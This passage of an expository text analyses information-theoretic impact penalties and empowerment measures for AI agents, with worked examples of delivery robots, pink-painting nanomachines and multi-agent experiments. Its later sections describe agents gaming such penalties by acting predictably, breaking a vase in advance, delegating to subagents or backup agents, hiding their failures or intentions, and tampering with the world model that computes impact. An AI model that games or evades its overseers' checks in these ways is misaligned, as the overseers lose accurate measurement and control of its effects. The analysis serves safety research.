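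Coarser readings would solve part of the problem, since a robot could no longer earn bits for differences of a hundredth of a metre, but they would still detect a bent leg. Another common remedy is to judge the skills only by the robot's position on the floor. This makes the robots travel, but someone has to choose the variables of interest, and the robots then neglect skills such as turning or flipping. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes DUSDi, a method that raises the information between skills and chosen target variables while lowering it for the others. The paper's own method also limits side effects on the other variables, and it works with distance-based methods such as LSD as well.

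### What the distances get wrong

Mutual information handles natural change better than distance from the starting state does, as the rain example showed. In the Sushi world, penalizing that distance made the robot take the dish away. If the robot leaves the belt alone whatever else it does, the person always eats the sushi, so the robot's actions share no information with the empty plate.

An inaction baseline removes most natural change from the distance, but inaction can itself be disastrous. A self-driving car on a bend crashes if it does nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty measured relative to that crash would not discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car. Mutual information instead compares each action with the average over the agent's options, so it would reflect the spill if some ways of driving caused it and others did not.

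Distances can also depend on how the state is described, as LSD's trouble with camera images shows. A reversible recoding of the images could change the distances between them but would not change the mutual information.

These strengths suggest using both kinds of measure. An overseer can first use interventional information to find which variables depend on the agent's choices, and then report how much each one changes in its own units. For the power button, the first step gives 1 bit and rules out the sunset, and the second gives the number of houses that lose electricity, a million. The overseer still has to decide which units matter, but doesn't need a single distance measure for the whole world.

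## Allowing for the information the task itself requires

A delivery robot is useful only if its deliveries depend on what people ask for. If a resident is equally likely to order a parcel to the kitchen or the study, and the robot takes it to the right room, the parcel's final position shares 1 bit of information with the order, and the robot's actions carry that bit. An overseer who penalised all the mutual information between actions and outcomes would therefore penalise the delivery as well as side effects such as a broken vase, and a strong enough penalty would prevent both.

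### How many bits success requires

Suppose people may ask a warehouse robot for any of 1,024 items, all equally likely. Let G be the request, Y the item that arrives and e the probability that it is the wrong one. Fano's inequality gives the least information that the request and the outcome must share:

I(G;Y) ≥ log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

Here N is the number of possible requests and h is the coin entropy used earlier. To see why this holds, suppose a clerk sees only the item and must infer the request. Telling the clerk whether the robot made a mistake supplies at most h(e) bits. If it made none, the item identifies the request. If it made one, N − 1 requests remain, so the clerk still lacks at most log₂(N − 1) bits. The clerk's uncertainty after seeing the item is therefore at most h(e) + e log₂(N − 1), compared with log₂ N before.

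A robot that succeeds 95 per cent of the time needs at least 10 − 0.286 − 0.500, or 9.2 bits, of mutual information between the request and the item. If the request affects the item only through the robot's actions, then by the data processing inequality the actions and the item must share at least as many bits.

| Success rate | Least information possible (bits) | Information if the robot fetches nothing when it fails (bits) |
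|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 60% | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 |

A cap of 5 bits therefore limits the robot to a success rate of about 60 per cent, and it can reach that rate only by bringing a random wrong item whenever it fails. A robot that brings nothing when it fails can succeed only half the time under the same cap, because the clerk then knows that any item that arrives is the right one. A cap on information would thus favour a robot that hides its failures by bringing wrong items over one that brings nothing.

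The requirement depends on how unpredictable the requests are. If people always ask for the same item, the robot can succeed every time with 0 bits.

### From success to capacity

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, by Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Jobst Heitzig, makes Fano's bound the lowest link in a chain:

B ≤ I(G;ξ) ≤ I(A→ξ) ≤ E

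The paper concerns the power of a person who has a goal G and acts alongside a robot. Here ξ is the sequence of states that follows. The paper does not apply the chain to an AI agent's impact, but the mathematics also holds if G is a user's request and A is the agent's sequence of actions.

B is a lower bound derived from the person's probability of success. Each possible goal is assigned the probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it. In the simplest version, the average of these probabilities replaces the success rate in Fano's inequality. For the warehouse robot, B is 9.2 bits.

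I(G;ξ) is goal revelation, the amount an observer learns about the goal from what happens. I(A→ξ) is the directed information from the actions to the states. E, a form of empowerment, is the largest value that I(A→ξ) can take over all ways of acting. The agent's actual behaviour is one of those ways, so its I(A→ξ) cannot exceed E.

The middle inequality follows from an identity:

I(A→ξ) = I(G;ξ) + I(A→ξ|G)

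The last term, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal-blind influence, is the information the actions generate that the goal does not explain. Suppose the warehouse robot's errors come from random choices in its own software. Its actions then share all 10 bits with the item that arrives, 9.2 from the request and 0.8 from the errors.

The identity assumes that the goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. This can fail when an AI agent works for someone else. A resident who asks the robot to fetch dinner may also lay the table, and the laid table is evidence of the request even if the robot does nothing. An overseer who measures how much information the world contains about the request has to exclude the effects of the user's own actions.

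A large capacity does not imply that the outcome reveals the goal, as the earlier example of a person with seven irrelevant switches showed. With m switches and T steps, the capacity is T log₂(m + 1) bits, which can grow without limit while the person remains unable to attain any goal. An agent's designer can remove such switches to reduce the agent's capacity without impairing its task. But a limit on total capacity alone does not guarantee that the agent will lose the useless part rather than the part its task requires.

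An outcome can also reveal a person's goal without achieving it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface that achieves either of two goals 90 per cent of the time and otherwise ends in the same failure whatever the goal was. The outcome reveals 0.9 bits about the goal. If someone swaps the controls so that pursuing each goal produces the other, the outcome still reveals 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want, and the floor B drops from 0.531 bits to zero.

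Similarly, a warehouse robot that always fetches the item next to the right one transmits the full 10 bits about the request and fails every time. An overseer therefore cannot assume that the task needed information just because it is about the request, and exempting all such information would also exempt perfectly reliable sabotage.

Many requests are looser than these. Someone who asks for "something to write with" will accept a pen or a pencil. For such cases the paper proves a second floor:

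I(G;ξ) ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here p is the success rate and q is the chance that an outcome would satisfy a request picked at random. If each item satisfies 32 of the 1,024 requests on average, q is 1/32, and a success rate of 95 per cent requires only 4.5 bits. An overseer can estimate p and q from records of requests and results, and then work out roughly the smallest allowance a real task could need.

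### Request, observation and discretion

An agent's actions may depend on what people ask for, on what it observes and on choices of its own. The chain rule divides the entropy of the actions accordingly:

H(A) = I(A;G) + I(A;O|G) + H(A|G,O)

where O is what the agent observed before acting. Suppose the delivery robot takes the parcel to the room named in the order, enters by whichever of two doors it finds unlocked, and tosses a coin to choose the short or the long path. If all the possibilities are equally likely, each term is 1 bit.

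Observation is often as necessary as the request. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how far a controller can reduce the uncertainty of a system:

ΔH(with observation) ≤ ΔH(without observation) + I(X;C)

X is the system's state before the controller acts, C is the controller's state, which determines its action, and ΔH is the drop in the system's entropy. The first term on the right is the largest drop that any action can achieve without observing the system. Each bit the controller observes can therefore remove at most one more bit of uncertainty.

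The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* treats a controller that observes as a collection of controllers that do not. Once C is known, the average remaining uncertainty about X is H(X|C), and the action can reduce it by no more than the best blind action could. Averaging over C gives a lower limit on the final entropy conditional on C. The unconditional final entropy is at least as high, and rearranging gives the result.

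Their main example has the same structure as the greenhouse heater. Pressing the button blindly removes none of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the heater, while a robot that sees the heater can remove all of it. If the robot misreads the heater 10 per cent of the time, it gains 0.531 bits of information from looking and removes exactly that much uncertainty. The information an agent needs also depends on its tools, since a button that always turned the heater on would remove the whole bit without any observation.

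Some systems need constant observation. In a chaotic system where every available action doubles the uncertainty at each step, for example, the controller must gather at least 1 bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing.

A heater that is always off also has zero entropy, so low entropy does not imply success. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to more general convex cost functions, which can express how undesirable an outcome is.

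 The same 2021 paper uses information measures to reduce drag in a turbulent flow along a wall.

Touchette and Lloyd's limit concerns information that flows into the agent. If every action changes the system's entropy by the same amount, a controller reaches the limit exactly when it shares no information with the final state. The perfect heater robot is an example.

An agent also needs to know how its environment works. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an environment with n states and m possible actions in each. If an observer starts with a uniform distribution over all the ways the environment could respond to those actions, learning which deterministic policy is optimal gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment, or 20 bits for ten states with four actions in each.

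With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ deterministic policies. Swapping the effects of two actions changes which policy is best, turning an environment that favors one policy into an environment that favors another. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, ignoring ties, which are negligibly rare. Learning the optimal policy narrows the possible environments to 1/mⁿ of the original set.

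The result assumes that the agent sees the full state, has no memory and maximises a reward that depends on the state. It covers only optimal policies, so it does not establish how much a good but suboptimal agent must know. It also holds for any non-constant reward, so an optimal policy for flooding a house carries as many bits about the environment as an optimal policy for cleaning it. This quantity therefore cannot measure harm.

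A penalty on discretion, H(A|G,O), is zero for a robot that always takes the short path, regardless of how many vases it breaks. Discretion seems the natural thing to penalise because it is the entropy left in the actions once the request and the observations are known, but this robot's actions have none left. On-policy information is also zero for this robot, and goal-blind influence has the same defect.

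Exempting the other two sources, orders and observations, is no better, because a harmful act does as much damage when one of them prompts it. Impact depends on where the information ends up and whether the task required it to be there.

### Leaving out the task variable or conditioning on it

The forum reader who replied to the 2017 proposal to minimise empowerment suggested limiting empowerment over most, but not all, dimensions of the outcome. For the delivery robot, an overseer would leave the parcel's position out of the measure and include everything else.

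This exemption is not enough when the task has further consequences. If the resident unwraps the parcel where it arrives, the wrapping ends up in that room's bin, and the bin's contents then share 1 bit of mutual information with the robot's choice of room. The overseer has exempted the parcel but still penalises the robot for the bin. The robot could avoid that penalty by preventing anyone from opening parcels.

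Conditioning on the request G excludes information about the bin from the measure, but it can also hide a real influence, as conditioning on the timer did for the heater. If the request determines the robot's path, the path and the vase share no information given the request. The overseer can recover the 0.311 bits by holding the request constant and setting the path at random.

The overseer can also condition on the task variable T, and penalise

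I(A;Y|T)

In the parcel example, T is the room where the parcel ends up. Anyone who knows the room can predict which bin holds the wrapping, so the bin adds nothing to the measured impact. The vase still counts if the robot can reach the same room by either path.

Yudkowsky's example of an AI told to paint cars pink is a harder test. Suppose the AI has three equally likely options for a car: it can leave it alone, use ordinary pink paint, or use pink nanomachines that go on copying themselves after the car is covered. Two thirds of the time the car ends up painted, and someone who knows this is still unsure which paint the AI used. Learning the action then removes 1 bit of uncertainty about replication. If the car is unpainted there is nothing to learn, so

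I(A; replication | painted) = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.667 bits

People notice the new colour whenever the car is painted. An observer who knows about the paint can't predict this any better by also knowing the AI's action, so noticing scores 0. The designer wants this, because otherwise the AI would have a reason to stop people from seeing the car.

If self-replicating paint is the only paint available, every painted car comes with replication, so the conditional information between the action and replication falls to 0. The measure then exempts the spread of the nanomachines, just as it exempts people noticing the colour, because both always accompany a painted car.

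The same thing can happen when ordinary paint is available but the AI rarely uses it. If the AI paints two thirds of the cars and uses the replicating paint on 99 per cent of those, the conditional information is only 0.054 bits. An overseer should therefore assign the probabilities of the different paints instead of taking them from the AI's behaviour.

Conditioning on a result can also create mutual information between variables that don't influence each other. Suppose the AI and the car's owner each toss a separate coin to decide whether to paint the car pink. If the car is pink and the AI did not paint it, the owner must have. Conditional on whether the car is pink, the AI's choice and the owner's share 0.189 bits.

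### Charging only for the excess

Instead of exempting particular variables, an overseer could allow the agent as many bits as the task requires and penalise the rest:

excess = I_π(A;Y) − min I_π′(A;Y)

The minimum is over all policies π′ that succeed at least as often as the overseer demands. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a related quantity, van Dijk and Polani's relevant goal information, which is the least information about its goal that a policy must use.

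The minimum information a task requires may be hard to compute in a complicated environment. Fano's bound can replace it. When the request affects the world only through the agent, the bound never exceeds the true minimum, so using it cannot understate the excess.

For the delivery robot, the task requires 1 bit. A robot that picks its path at random has 1.311 bits of mutual information, an excess of 0.311 bits. But a robot that always takes the long path and one that always takes the short path both have an excess of zero, so succeeding with the least information does not guarantee safety.

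The allowance can also penalize a robot for being more reliable than required. If the overseer demands a success rate of 95 per cent, the warehouse robot is allowed 9.2 bits, and a robot that never makes a mistake is penalized for exceeding that by 0.8 bits. The overseer could avoid this by allowing each robot the minimum for its own success rate. Even then, the total does not show whether the robot used the bits for the task. A robot that neglected the requests could use its allowance for something else, unless the overseer checked the task separately.

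### Following causal paths

Conditioning failed in the pink-car case because it accounts only for which events occur together. A causal graph can separate the effects by their causes. People notice the car because of its colour, whereas the nanomachines cause the replication, which would continue even if the colour were not visible.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use this kind of separation for a different purpose. They use the term "delicate state" for parts of the world that are hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as the preferences of a recommendation system's users. The agent gets credit only for the effects of its action that do not pass through the delicate state. They calculate this credit by replacing the delicate state with the values it would have had after a default action.

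Suppose one video earns 6 clicks and doesn't change the viewer's tastes. Another earns 5 clicks and makes the viewer more predictable, which brings 4 more clicks later. An ordinary agent picks the second video because it earns 9 clicks in total. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates the later clicks as if the viewer's tastes were what they would have been by default, so it values the second video at 5 and picks the first.

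If the second video earned 7 clicks immediately, the agent would choose it, and the viewer's tastes would change anyway. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method removes the incentive to use the delicate state but may leave side effects on it. Citing Armstrong and Gorman, they add that an agent might systematically influence a state that shares mutual information with its utility, even without an incentive to do so. Their method is therefore safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that unmotivated effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet.

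An impact measure can reverse this method by blocking the paths that run through the result people asked for and measuring the information that arrives by all other paths. For the car, the overseer would simulate a world in which onlookers see the colour the car would have had without the AI, while everything else responds to what the AI did. Onlookers noticing the colour then scores 0 bits. Replication scores 1 bit, even if replicating paint is the only kind available, because the nanomachines still spread in the simulation.

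The answer depends on how the designer draws the graph. If the graph has a single variable for "covered in pink paint", with an arrow from it to replication, blocking that variable exempts the nanomachines again. To avoid this, the designer must already have distinguished the colour of the paint from what the paint does.

The calculation also needs a default action and a reliable causal model. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify the path-specific effects they need, except for effects within one time step. An experiment would need a car that is pink for the nanomachines but unpainted for the onlookers, which is impossible.

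### Permitting a chosen effect

Armstrong and Levinstein start by comparing worlds with the AI on and off, and look for ways to allow one intended effect. They consider lowering the weight of the penalty until the AI does something useful, but warn that the first useful action may already be dangerous.

They prefer to specify the permitted effect. If the AI's job is to send a message O, the penalty can compare the world where the AI is on and sends O with the world where the AI is off and O is sent anyway. The second case is possible if a backup system sends random messages, since one of them could be O. This blocks every route of influence except the message, which can still do any amount of harm.

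A safer version conditions on a sign of success. In their example, an AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and without the AI a random process picks one. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty compares the world where the AI's advice led to the announcement with one where a lucky random pick did. The AI can raise the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, which is almost 10 bits of optimisation, but the successful world has to look like one that luck could have produced.

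For the car, this compares cars the AI painted with cars that became pink without it. If people who paint cars use ordinary paint, the nanomachines make it certain that the AI was involved, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence for replication is 1 bit. It remains 1 bit even if the AI has no other paint. The table gives the score for each approach, assuming that the AI's available options are equally likely in the first four rows and that it uses the replicating paint in the last.

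| Exemption | Replication, both paints available (bits) | Replication, only replicating paint (bits) | People noticing (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.918 | 1 | 0.918 or 1 |
| Leave the colour out | 0.918 | 1 | 0.918 or 1 |
| Condition on whether the car is painted | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| Block the paths through the colour | 0.918 | 1 | 0 |
| Compare with cars that people painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |

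The last approach needs a world in which the task gets done acceptably without the AI, so Armstrong and Levinstein want success without the AI to be reasonably likely. If the only other people who paint cars also use nanomachines, replication scores 0. If nobody else could do the task, there is no world to compare with.

For one such task, deflecting an asteroid with a laser, they propose using two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice calculates one coordinate for aiming the laser and Bob calculates the other. Each AI's objective covers only worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the second coordinate, so giving a correct answer has little impact. In reality both AIs are on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

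The arrangement fails if Alice can find out that Bob is on, because her instructions do not cover a world in which she observes this. The arrangement also shows how systems that each have a low impact could do great damage together, which Armstrong and Levinstein list as a known problem.

They consider having each AI learn a general concept of low impact from worlds where the other AI is off, then apply it in worlds where the other is on. But the rule "do nothing if the other AI is off, and start a nuclear war if it is on" also has a low impact in every world used for learning, and they found no easy way to rule out such artificial concepts.

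### Whether the exemption needs human values

Yudkowsky doubts that any formula can separate the consequences people accept from those they do not. A cure for cancer makes patients feel better, reduces hospitals' income and raises the world's population, all of which people who ask for the cure presumably accept. They would not accept a cure that multiplied and consumed the biosphere, although that too would follow from carrying out the task. If the only difference is that one outcome is acceptable and the other is bad, the designer must again specify human values, which an impact measure was meant to avoid.

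He considers whether a measure could exempt whatever normally follows from the task, since most ways of painting a car lead people to notice the colour and few lead to self-replicating machines. This difference can be measured in bits. Suppose 99 out of 100 equally likely ways of painting a car use ordinary paint and the other uses replicating paint. The forecast about replication given ordinary paint diverges by 0.0145 bits from the average forecast across all 100 ways, while the forecast given replicating paint diverges by 6.64 bits.

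Yudkowsky's own counterexample is an AI that shuts down a nuclear power plant. People want it to take special care not to release radioactivity, even if most ways of shutting down the plant would release some. If 99 out of 100 ways cause a leak, the same calculation assigns 0.0145 bits to a leak and 6.64 bits to a clean shutdown. A penalty on unusual outcomes would then push the AI towards a leak.

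The argument is strongest for effects that come from the requested result itself. Suppose a pink car always cheers up its owner and always distracts a passing driver, who crashes. The colour causes both effects, with the same probabilities. Relabelling outcomes does not change mutual information, so both effects get the same score under every exemption in the table, and telling them apart requires a judgement about crashes.

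It is weaker against effects that another way of doing the task would avoid. To count the nanomachines as impact, the overseer needs a causal graph that separates them from the colour, or an example of a car painted acceptably. Either choice requires some judgement about what people want, but much less than a full account of human values would.

Yudkowsky allows that a particular task may have only a few further consequences that need permission, so people could list them. Such a list is safer than a list of forbidden effects because the penalty still applies to any effect that nobody thought of. But leaving a consequence off the list can still cause harm. If the designers forget to permit people to notice the colour, an AI that can interfere with people's eyesight has a reason to do so.

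## Using the measure as a penalty or as a monitor

Any agent that maximises task reward minus a penalty has a reason to look for ways to reduce the penalty without doing less harm, because it only needs to change the quantity in the formula. For example, an AI that stops people from noticing a pink car lowers its impact score in a way its designers didn't want. The delivery robot could make several such moves, and the three main versions of the measure give them very different scores.

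### How the robot can lower its score

The simplest way for an agent to avoid the penalty is to become predictable. Suppose again that a delivery is worth 10 by the short path and 9 by the long one. A robot penalized for on-policy information takes the short path every time, however heavy the penalty, because it then earns the full 10 and incurs no penalty. An agent can avoid a penalty on directed information in the same way.

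Sometimes the robot's orders force it to vary its path, for example if only the short path leads to the kitchen and only the long one to the study. The robot can still remove the mutual information between its path and the vase's state by breaking the vase before it sets off, because no later choice then affects the vase. Amodei and colleagues warned that a penalty on empowerment could have this result. The robot can also move the vase to a hall that both paths cross, where every trip has a 0.5 chance of breaking it. If the robot takes each path half the time, this move cuts the mutual information from 0.311 bits to 0 but raises the chance of breakage from 0.25 to 0.5.

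The robot can also rely on another agent. It might send a courier who always takes the short path and accepts no further instructions. Or it might deliver the parcel itself while an identical backup robot is ready to do the same if the first is off.

The table gives the scores for each case. Capacity is calculated for the robot's choice of path at the time of the delivery, and the on/off column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence for the vase.

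| What the robot does | Chance that the vase breaks | On-policy information (bits) | Capacity (bits) | On/off comparison (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes each path half the time | 0.25 | 0.311 | 0.322 | 0.138 |
| Always takes the long path | 0 | 0 | 0.322 | 0 |
| Always takes the short path | 0.5 | 0 | 0.322 | 0.311 |
| Breaks the vase first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Moves the vase to the hall | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.311 |
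| Sends the courier | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.311 |
| Always takes the short path, with a backup robot ready | 0.5 | 0 | 0.322 | 0 |

On-policy information does not detect any of the harmful responses. A penalty on capacity does not depend on which path the robot picks, so it cannot make the robot prefer the long path. It can only encourage moves that reduce later options, which here are breaking the vase, moving it and sending the courier. An overseer could instead compute the capacity at the start, when the robot can still choose whether to break the vase. The result is 1 bit whatever the robot then does, so the penalty has no effect on its behaviour.

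The on/off comparison rises with the chance of breakage in every row except the last, so it is the best penalty of the three. However, it gives a dangerous robot with a backup the same score as a safe robot.

### Subagents and backup agents

The courier is a subagent, an agent that another agent creates or recruits to act for it. Naiff and Goel summarise Stuart Armstrong's analysis of how subagents get round impact measures. Some measures are indexical, meaning they are defined by what one particular agent can do. If an indexical measure discourages the agent from gaining abilities, the agent can give them to a subagent instead, but creating a subagent doesn't help if the measure discourages the agent from losing abilities.

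A penalty on capacity is open to this trick because capacity is indexical and penalising it discourages the agent from having influence. The trick works only if the agent does not control the subagent once it starts to act. If the courier still takes orders, the robot can choose the courier's path, and the robot's capacity over the vase is 0.322 bits again. The trick also fails if the penalty discourages the agent from creating the subagent. Naiff and Goel add that the agent may not need to build anything, since it could persuade a person to do the work.

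Measures based on the state of the world avoid this problem because a broken vase counts the same whoever broke it. The on/off comparison is one such measure, provided the courier would have stayed at home if the robot had been off.

Armstrong also noticed that backup agents defeat the on/off comparison by changing the baseline. Suppose two AIs have the same task and either would take over if the other failed. Each can reason that its inaction would change almost nothing, so each assigns itself almost no impact, however much they change the world together.

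When the designers supply the backup, they can compare the actual world with one in which both robots are off, which restores the score of 0.311 bits. Choosing a baseline is harder if the robot builds the backup itself. The score is zero if the baseline switches the robot off from today onwards, because the backup stays in place, but 0.311 bits if the robot never ran in the baseline, because then there is no backup. However, a baseline that reaches far back also encourages the robot to offset old effects, as described at the start. An overseer could use both baselines and investigate any plan on which they disagree.

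An agent can also tamper with the impact calculation. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent that evaluates impact with its own world model has an incentive to change the model until its plans look harmless. They found little research on this problem for low-impact agents. Using a separate model that the agent cannot edit would prevent the most direct form of tampering, but the agent might still influence the data that the model learns from.

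### Setting the weight or the cap

Even a good measure needs a sensible weight. Suppose the robot receives an on/off penalty that leaves out the parcel, and it now breaks the vase on one in a hundred trips along the long path. The robot can also stay at home.

| Plan | Task reward | On/off score for the vase (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Short path | 10 | 0.311 |
| Long path | 9 | 0.005 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

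With a weight below about 3.3 per bit, the penalty is too small to matter and the robot takes the short path. With a weight above about 1,790, the robot stays at home, because even the long path's tiny score brings a penalty larger than the value of the delivery. With any weight in between, the robot takes the long path.

Naiff and Goel describe the natural way to find a range of penalty weights that is both safe and useful. The designers start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does its task. This works if such a range exists and the designers can recognise it. They doubt both conditions, since the range may be narrow or unstable, and the agent may foresee long-term effects that people do not.

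A small change to the example removes the range of weights that lead to the long path. Suppose the long path is so slow that the delivery is worth only 5, and the robot breaks the vase on 40 per cent of trips along it, which gives a score of 0.236 bits. The robot now stays at home if the weight is above about 32 and takes the short path if it is below. A designer who gradually lowers the weight will see the robot switch in one small step from staying idle to taking the most dangerous path.

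A cap on impact avoids this jump. Amodei and colleagues mention giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact, within which it does its task as well as it can. With a budget of 0.25 bits, the robot in the modified example takes the long path. Naiff and Goel's comparison with investment leads to a similar idea. Investors reject a portfolio if another is better on both return and risk. An overseer can likewise plot each plan's task reward against its impact, discard any plan if another is better on both, and choose among the rest. The long path remains among the choices, although no penalty weight would select it.

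It is hard to decide how many bits a cap should allow. If an event can happen only with the agent on, and is unlikely even then, its on/off score is roughly half its probability with the agent on. A cap of 0.01 bits therefore allows about a 2 per cent chance of the event, whether it is a broken vase or a house fire. The cap must also apply to everything the agent does in total. If it applies to each delivery separately, a hundred deliveries with independent 2 per cent risks of fire have an 87 per cent chance of causing at least one.

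Designers should also record actual harm at each weight they try, because a stronger penalty can increase it. Suppose that the penalty is on capacity, and that breaking the vase first takes extra time, which lowers the robot's reward by 0.5. At weights below about 1.6, the robot takes the short path and breaks the vase on half its trips. At higher weights, it does better by breaking the vase first, so it breaks the vase on every trip while the measured impact falls to zero.

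### Experiments on influence

It is unclear whether anyone has trained an agent to minimise mutual information or empowerment to avoid side effects, so the responses in the first table come from calculation. Several experiments use closely related quantities for other purposes, and most of these experiments reward influence.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) describes two earlier studies that come close to minimising this measure. To make a video-game opponent more hostile, Guckelsberger and colleagues designed it to minimise the player's empowerment while maximising both its own empowerment and its influence over the player's next state. Agents rewarded for influencing the player mostly stayed nearby. Strouse and colleagues trained agents to signal or hide their intentions by adjusting the mutual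 information between their actions and their goals. An impact penalty that reduced this information would encourage agents to hide their intentions from overseers.

Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing one another. At each step, an agent k asks how another agent j would have behaved if k had acted differently. Its influence reward is

c = Σ D(P(aⱼ|aₖ,sⱼ)‖P(aⱼ|sⱼ))

where the sum runs over the other agents, aₖ and aⱼ are the two agents' actions, and sⱼ is what j can see. On average, this is the mutual information between their actions. It is an on-policy quantity, so a predictable agent would earn nothing.

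Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games in which agents collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate. In Cleanup, an agent has to clean a river, and in Harvest, the apples are a shared resource that agents can exhaust. In both games, agents with the influence reward eventually earned more as a group than agents without it, and in Harvest the agents without it barely learned. The researchers ran each of the best settings with five random seeds.

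One influential agent in Cleanup moved only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour could infer from its movements that there were apples out of view. Penalising this influence would push the agent towards movements that reveal nothing, and the group would lose a useful signal. Counting influence over people as impact could similarly discourage an assistant from telling its users anything they might act on.

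In a second experiment, the agents could send messages, and the influence reward applied only to those messages. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds for each game, agents that were more open to influence earned more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The listeners learned only from the game's own rewards, so they had no reason to follow useless messages. These results are evidence that influence can be helpful, but not that it usually is. Jaques and colleagues caution that influence through actions need not be cooperative, and that honest messages may depend on agents meeting repeatedly.

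Later work uses variants of this quantity. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a reward for an agent's causal influence on other agents' next states. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, reward two simulated agents for influence in both directions, so each benefits from both affecting the other and responding to it. They report that rewards for this kind of mutual understanding led the agents to seek each other out, while curiosity alone did not.

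### Increasing a person's influence

An assistant can also earn reward for increasing a person's empowerment. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds that empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to the assistant's ordinary reward. The assistant can then earn reward by clearing obstacles for the person, without having to guess where the person wants to go.

In one simulated test, four blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that chose between two possible goals, one of them correct, always succeeded, and the person needed 2.57 steps on average. When the real goal was missing from its list, its success rate fell to 55 per cent, because the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The empowerment assistant succeeded in all 100 trials, but the person took 4.8 steps.

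Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with help from a software copilot. To save computation, they replaced empowerment with the variance of the craft's position across ten random simulations. People landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one that received this variance as a bonus. When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the person and hovered, which kept the craft stable but made landing impossible. A reward for influence can therefore be weighted too heavily, just as a penalty can.

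Helping one person can reduce another's influence. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with movable boxes. They measured the bystander's influence as the on-policy mutual information between the bystander's next three actions and the resulting state. They then compared this influence under the trained assistant and under an assistant that acted at random.

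They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

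More power did not always make the assistant worse for the bystander. The goal-inferring assistant often froze the bystander, which Yang and colleagues say happened because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment assistant calculated the user's future options assuming that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing the bystander.

These figures depend on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there. This counted as a loss of influence because the baseline was an assistant moving boxes at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, it would have counted as no change.

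Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original empowerment assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one raised it in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. A designer who wants to protect bystanders therefore has to decide whose influence counts and how much, since the formula for mutual information specifies neither.

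### High capacity as a sign of safety

*C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) rewards a robot for its own capacity and treats high capacity as safe, the opposite of the proposal to penalise empowerment. The robots in the paper steer around obstacles. A robot that can still reach many places without a collision has room to brake or swerve, while one speeding towards a wall has hardly any.

In a continuous world without noise, the usual capacity is infinite, so Daubt and Redder replace it with the logarithm of the volume that the robot can reach without hitting anything. The reward at a state x is

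r(x) = r_d(x) log(cV(x))

where r_d is a navigation reward between 0 and 1, V is the reachable volume, and c is a safety coefficient. A smaller c makes the robot more cautious. For example, when c is 10, doubling the volume from 4 to 8 units multiplies the reward by 1.19. When c is 0.5, the same doubling multiplies it by 2. But c can also be too small. If cV falls below 1, the logarithm is negative, and approaching the target makes the reward worse.

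Daubt and Redder estimate the volume by simulating many possible movements over a fixed time. If the time is too long, every movement may end in a collision, which makes the estimate zero. If it is too short, the robot gets no warning of the obstacle. They suggest using the time the robot needs to stop from its top speed.

They tested a simulated drone on 100 maps.

| Reward | Success rate | Average time to clear the obstacle (seconds) |
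|---|---|---|
| Navigation only | 82% | 6.56 |
| With capacity, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 |
| With capacity, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 |
| With capacity, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 |

With c at 1, the drone also spent 72 per cent less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle. Daubt and Redder did not compare their method with other approaches to safe learning, so the results show an improvement only over a drone with no added safety reward.

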